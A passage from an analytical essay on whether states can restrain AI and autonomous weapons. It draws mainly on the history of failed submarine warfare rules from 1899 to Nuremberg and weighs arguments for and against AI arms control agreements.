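In a note to the reposted essay, Maas wrote that it was "not yet" his view that restraint was warranted for AI, but that he wanted to keep restraint as a backup. The 2025 book does not appear to go much further, and his support for restraint is still mostly an argument that states could exercise it. Chesterman describes Maas as rejecting pessimism about governing AI while seeing reasons for both optimism and pessimism in past arms control. Maas also declines to discuss which values or goals an AI regime should pursue, since these may change.

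### Early rules and treaties without the great powers

If states can hold back, they might find it easier to do so before a weapon becomes important to them. Early rules have a mixed record. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned bullets that exploded inside the body. Its wording did not cover the expanding bullets that soon followed, but states banned those in 1899, partly by comparing them to exploding bullets, so the old rule was still useful after it had become outdated.

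Limits on air warfare were less successful. The same 1899 conference banned dropping bombs from balloons for five years, because delegates expected more accurate airships to follow. An expiry date is a simple way to make a rule adaptable, since states have to reconsider the technology when the rule lapses. When they did so in 1907, aircraft looked useful, and too few states accepted a renewal. The first successful bombing from an aeroplane came four years later.

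Early rules are also hard to justify because nobody can yet point to victims. At the 1899 conference the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan objected to a ban on gas shells because nobody had developed them, so nobody could prove they were cruel. In Geneva in 2026 the US similarly argued that nobody had shown a need for new limits on LAWS. Chesterman thinks major changes in global institutions require a crisis, and he traces much of the taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. If he is right, early rules are useful mainly as drafts for later ones and don't protect the first victims.

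Wan and colleagues recommend copying the Oslo Process rather than waiting for a crisis or for consensus in the CCW. That process produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions after talks in the CCW had stalled. The participating states agreed on the goal before they negotiated, gave themselves two years, allowed votes and included civil society groups. The CCW's decision of November 2026 sets a date for the next report, but it doesn't commit states to a binding treaty, and every party keeps its veto.

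By Wan and colleagues' count, 111 states have joined the cluster munitions convention, but the US, Russia and China have not. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty has still hurt the reputations of those who use the weapons. That is plausible, but they don't measure the damage, and it evidently wasn't enough to stop either army.

Some members have also found such treaties hard to keep when a neighbour has not joined. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in 2025. The same year Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia. Both treaties have lasted, with most of their members still in them. But the states that left were among those most likely to need the weapons, and a treaty on LAWS could also lose such states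 first.

An AI treaty might also attract mostly states with little to give up. Chesterman observes that states have tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments on LAWS as they become more able to deploy such weapons. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* asks whether agreements have any practical effect without the most powerful states. Agreements without those states could still have an indirect effect if members refused to buy or host the forbidden systems, or if allies wanted weapons that they could operate together.

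A smaller group could also experiment with inspection, which the great powers have mostly stopped doing. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Nobody yet has a proven way to inspect military software without exposing its secrets. Countries that already trust each other could take the first risks in looking for one.

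## What the failure of the submarine rules shows about AI weapons agreements

Submarines are the standard example of a weapon that rules failed to control. In *International Law Does Not Compute*, Maas sketches the long history of technology "driving, shaping and destroying" international law, though his article on the viability of arms control compares AI to nuclear weapons. The main comparison of submarines with AI is in Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which reviews more than forty attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the treaty on cluster munitions.

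### From the prize rules to Nuremberg

Under the old prize rules, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship before doing anything else. If the ship was carrying supplies for the enemy's war effort, the warship could seize it as a prize. It could sink the ship in some circumstances, but only after moving everyone on board to safety.

States wrote these rules for surface warships. Russia proposed a ban on submarines in 1899, but the other delegates voted it down. Many of them expected submarines to be useful only for defending coasts. The 1907 rules for war at sea did not mention submarines.

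A submarine could hardly obey the rules. According to Mallison's *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare*, an ocean-going German submarine of the First World War could stay underwater for 24 to 32 hours at about five knots. On the surface it managed 10 to 14 knots, at most half the speed of a destroyer. To search a ship it had to surface, where even a merchant ship could ram it. It also had no room for the people aboard a ship it sank. The submarine that sank the liner Lusitania had a crew of about 35, and the Lusitania was carrying almost 2,000 people.

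Germany followed the rules at first. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, which amounted to a blockade. Germany retaliated in February 1915 by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The US asked both sides to use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused. A German submarine sank the Lusitania on 7 May, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them American. After US protests, Germany ordered its commanders to spare passenger ships, and attacks on merchant ships rose and fell until the end of 1916.

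In January 1917 Germany announced unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning or providing for those aboard. The head of its naval staff had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. The campaign brought Britain close to defeat but also helped bring the US into the war in April.

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed banning submarines. France and others objected that the problem was how navies used them. A 1922 treaty restricting their use never came into force, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 did. Article 22 of that treaty applied the old rules to submarines by name, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025). No warship could sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew "in a place of safety", unless the ship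 persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather and the nearness of land or another ship made them safe. Most of the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, so that year states restated Article 22 in a separate protocol, which Germany joined.

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German ships to follow these rules. That evening a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning, apparently because the submarine's commander mistook the liner for an armed ship. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that sailed unlit near Britain or used their radios when stopped, and it later dropped the remaining limits. The US had supported abolishing submarines altogether at the 1930 conference, but it abandoned the rules within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December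 1941, when the navy told its fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare".

After the war the Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. The judges did not hold him guilty over attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they found that he had broken the 1936 rules, for instance by having neutral ships sunk without warning in war zones. They sentenced him to ten years on other grounds. They added no time for these breaches, citing a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway, and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the US had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

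The submarine rules are still law. Klein, Purcell and McNally (2026), in *Submarines Cannot Escape the Reach of International Law*, complain that scholars rarely examine how international law regulates submarines. States have concluded no new treaty specifically on submarine warfare since the 1930s. The US Navy's handbook for commanders still requires submarines to provide for the safety of the people aboard an enemy merchant ship before sinking it. But it exempts ships that sail in a convoy with enemy warships, carry more weapons than they need against pirates, or help enemy intelligence. It also exempts ships that sustain the enemy's war effort, if obeying the rule would put the submarine in imminent danger or prevent it from completing its mission. These exceptions would have covered much of the British merchant fleet in 1940.

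An article in E-International Relations argues that the law adapted to submarines and that navies became far more restrained after two world wars, so states could also restrain autonomous weapons after first using them. There have been too few submarine attacks since then to show this. A Lieber Institute article counts only three between 1945 and early 2025, in 1971, 1982 and 2010. All three targets were warships, so none tested the rule on merchant ships.

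### How well Maas's categories fit

Before 1914 the submarine was a clear case of direct disruption, because the prize rules assumed a warship that could safely stop beside its target and had room for the target's crew. It was also a case of indirect disruption, because a navy too weak to control the surface could now attack a stronger naval power's trade.

Maas's categories explain less about what happened after 1930. Article 22 named submarines, leaving no gap in the law and no doubt about which rule applied. The states that signed it had seen four years of submarine warfare. Submarines had also changed little by 1939, since Mallison describes only a small improvement in underwater speed between the wars. Navies still broke the rule in the Second World War, even though it covered the technology they were using, so the simple explanation that technology outpaced the law doesn't fit.

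States probably restated a rule that had already failed because it was the compromise left after the attempt to ban submarines failed. Britain depended on imports and wanted protection for its merchant ships, while France wanted to keep its submarines. Article 22 gave both countries some of what they wanted, and obeying it required no sacrifice until the next war.

The term "legal destruction" describes what navies did in wartime better than it describes the law. Commanders on all sides stopped following the rule, but states never repealed it. The Nuremberg judges excused Dönitz from punishment without declaring his conduct legal, which left the rule in place but made it look hard to enforce against anyone.

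### Why the rules failed

Scharre and Lamberth blame much of the failure on a rule that did not suit submarines. But submarines could sometimes follow it, at least in part. Lothar von Arnauld de la Perière, the most successful submarine commander in history, sank almost 200 ships, mostly in the Mediterranean. He usually surfaced first and let the crew get into their lifeboats. That would not always have met the 1930 standard, but it was much closer to the rule than sinking ships on sight.

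The way merchant ships defended themselves made this so dangerous elsewhere. Britain began arming them in 1913. Its ambassador assured the US that they would never fire first, but their captains had instructions to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. By November 1917 the Royal Navy also had 77 decoy ships, which looked like harmless merchant ships but carried hidden guns. In the Second World War, merchant ships could report a submarine's position by radio. A ship that does this is helping to fight, so it is hard to say that it deserves civilian protection. Convoys had a similar effect in that war, but they can't explain Germany's decision of January 1917, because Britain didn't introduce them for ocean trade until that May.

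Governments also justified their breaches as reprisals. Germany's breach in February 1915 was a response to the British blockade, but the US order of 1941 is much harder to explain as a reprisal. Japan had not yet waged a submarine campaign against merchant ships that the US could answer in kind, and American naval officers had discussed waging their own before Pearl Harbor.

The submarine rules may have failed more because the threat of reprisal was missing than because of actual reprisals. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of the enemy's response, not of international criticism, restrains armed forces in war. Early in the First World War, the British navy drove most German merchant ships off the oceans, so Germany had few left to lose. In the Second World War, the United States worried less about retaliation against its trade because the Japanese navy regarded American warships as its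 main targets.

The value of cutting off enemy supplies best explains when governments gave up the rules. By Mallison's figures, German submarines sank more than 11 million tons of shipping in the First World War and more than 23 million in the Second. US submarines sank about 5.4 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping, which he considers a major factor in Japan's defeat. The submarine's design and the enemy's defences made the rules hard to obey, but Germany abandoned them in 1917 when its leaders thought doing so could win the war and was worth the risk of fighting the US.

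Herbert Lin (2017) also points out, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that navies ignored humanitarian limits on submarines once those limits made them fight less effectively. He thinks militaries could ignore the laws of war in the same way once AI weapons are widespread.

### What carries over to AI

Scharre and Lamberth think arms control depends on whether states want it and whether it is feasible. States weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to stability. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether states can check on each other, and how many states have to take part. Submarines and AI weapons compare like this:

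| Condition | Submarines | AI weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Very high against a country that lived on imports | Possibly very high, but it varies with the use |
| Perceived horribleness | High, especially after the Lusitania | Disputed, since supporters expect fewer civilian deaths |
| Clarity | Low: legal against warships, restricted against merchant ships | Low for AI in general, higher for a narrow ban |
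| Ability to obey | Poor once merchant ships fought back | Depends on the limit |
| Verification | Easy to see a sinking, harder to show it was illegal | Hard, because the difference is in the software |
| States needed | A few naval powers | Many, as the technology is widely available |

The submarine rules failed even though violations were easy to detect, since the sinking of the Lusitania was public knowledge within a day. Violations look harder to detect with AI weapons, because even if inspectors examined a drone's software, an army could install a different version after they left.

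Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things that are easier to see. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Like Britain's proposal to abolish submarines, this would require states to give up much more than what worried them, and armies already rely heavily on small drones. Alternatives include rules on visible behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed ship may come to another navy's vessels, and limits on specialised chips or large-scale computing.

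Arms control seems to work better in wartime when the rule is clear. Germany and Britain bombed each other's cities in the Second World War but did not use gas on them. "No gas" was a simple rule, and Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban on submarines might have worked better than Article 22 because it would have been simple too. The evidence for this is limited because, as they acknowledge, many of the successful agreements cover weapons that were not very effective, and states are more willing to ban those completely. States never tried a complete ban on submarines, because those that valued them would not accept one.

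For a similar reason, Scharre and Lamberth argue that "no AI" would be about as practical as "no industrialization" in the 1890s. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants, is narrower and easier to understand, but it could still fail as the submarine rules did. A drone that needs a person's approval for each attack also needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. An army under heavy jamming would have much the same reason to remove the person as submarine captains facing armed merchant ships had for staying underwater.

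AI weapons are more promising for arms control in one respect, because limits on them can let an army keep most of the advantage it wants. A drone restricted to attacking tanks in a small area during a short flight would still be useful. Article 22, by contrast, took away the submarine's main advantage, since nobody in 1917 could build a submarine big enough to hold the crew of every ship it sank.

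The number of participants makes an agreement less likely to succeed. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI companies can alter global security faster than states can design regulations, so an agreement may need the cooperation of companies as well as governments.

Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status has had little or no effect on whether it succeeded. The submarine rules, for example, were binding and still failed. The argument in Geneva over a binding instrument still matters, because negotiating one can force states to say exactly what they will give up. But a protocol that copied the general wording of the September 2026 report would have most of Article 22's weaknesses and be less clear than Article 22 was.

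### The case against any AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg think the US should not want AI weapons agreements even if it could get them. They expect China to sign and then cheat, while American courts and institutions would make the US comply. They consider verification impossible, because the same model can do legal work, write phishing emails and help design proteins without any change an inspector could see. China is behind in chips and the most advanced models, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They want the US and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea access to chips, cloud computing, software and talent, and to move as fast as possible themselves.

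The submarine record does not support their view of who cheats. Britain misled the US about its armed merchant ships, and the US abandoned Article 22 within hours of entering the war. Both were democracies with independent courts, but the courts did not stop them. This is no reason to trust China, but it makes a weapons treaty less likely to bind only one side in a war.

The best reply to the rest of their argument is that it is mostly about AI in general, which Scharre and Lamberth also think states can't ban for military purposes. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would leave the US free to train larger models and restrict chip exports. Some limits are also worth keeping even if a rival cheats. A government that keeps AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons reduces its own risk of a mistaken launch. Scharre and Lamberth point out that its rival couldn't check that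 it had done so, but the rival would have a similar reason to do the same.

Denying China the technology also requires enforcement, which Dodge and Hochberg admit is poor. They mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. They think that with better controls, the West could keep its hold on key inputs for closer to ten years than five. Scharre and Lamberth warn that export controls can also push a country to build its own industry faster. If the US learned to track chips well enough to keep them from China, the same methods might help verify a limit on large-scale computing.

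Dodge and Hochberg's argument is more convincing for limits that would make an army less effective in battle, because each side would then need to check the other's software. They add that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it and did nothing, so even good inspections would not be enough unless governments were willing to act on the findings.

### What would settle the disagreements

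- **Design or military value.** If the submarine's design doomed the rules, German commanders who surfaced to warn ships in 1915 and 1916 should have lost far more submarines than those who attacked without warning in the same waters. Similar losses would suggest that navies could have obeyed and chose not to.
- **Whether a narrow limit can survive a war.** Scharre and Lamberth think some could, and Lin's comparison suggests otherwise. The evidence to look for is an army that can let drones attack people without an operator, is losing drones to jamming, and still holds back because its enemy does.
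- **Verification.** Dodge and Hochberg say it is impossible, while Scharre and Lamberth hope for inspection methods that don't reveal secrets. Two allies could run a trial in which one secretly changes a weapon's targeting software after an inspection and the other tries to detect it.
- **Who cheats.** Someone could go through the agreements that Scharre and Lamberth list and count violations by type of government, separating peacetime from war. Dodge and Hochberg's examples are Germany, the Soviet Union and Russia, which can't show how often democracies broke their own promises.
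- **Whether denial works.** If China's military AI falls further behind under stricter export controls, the US has less to gain from an agreement. If China keeps pace, the US will have given up its chance to negotiate from a stronger position.
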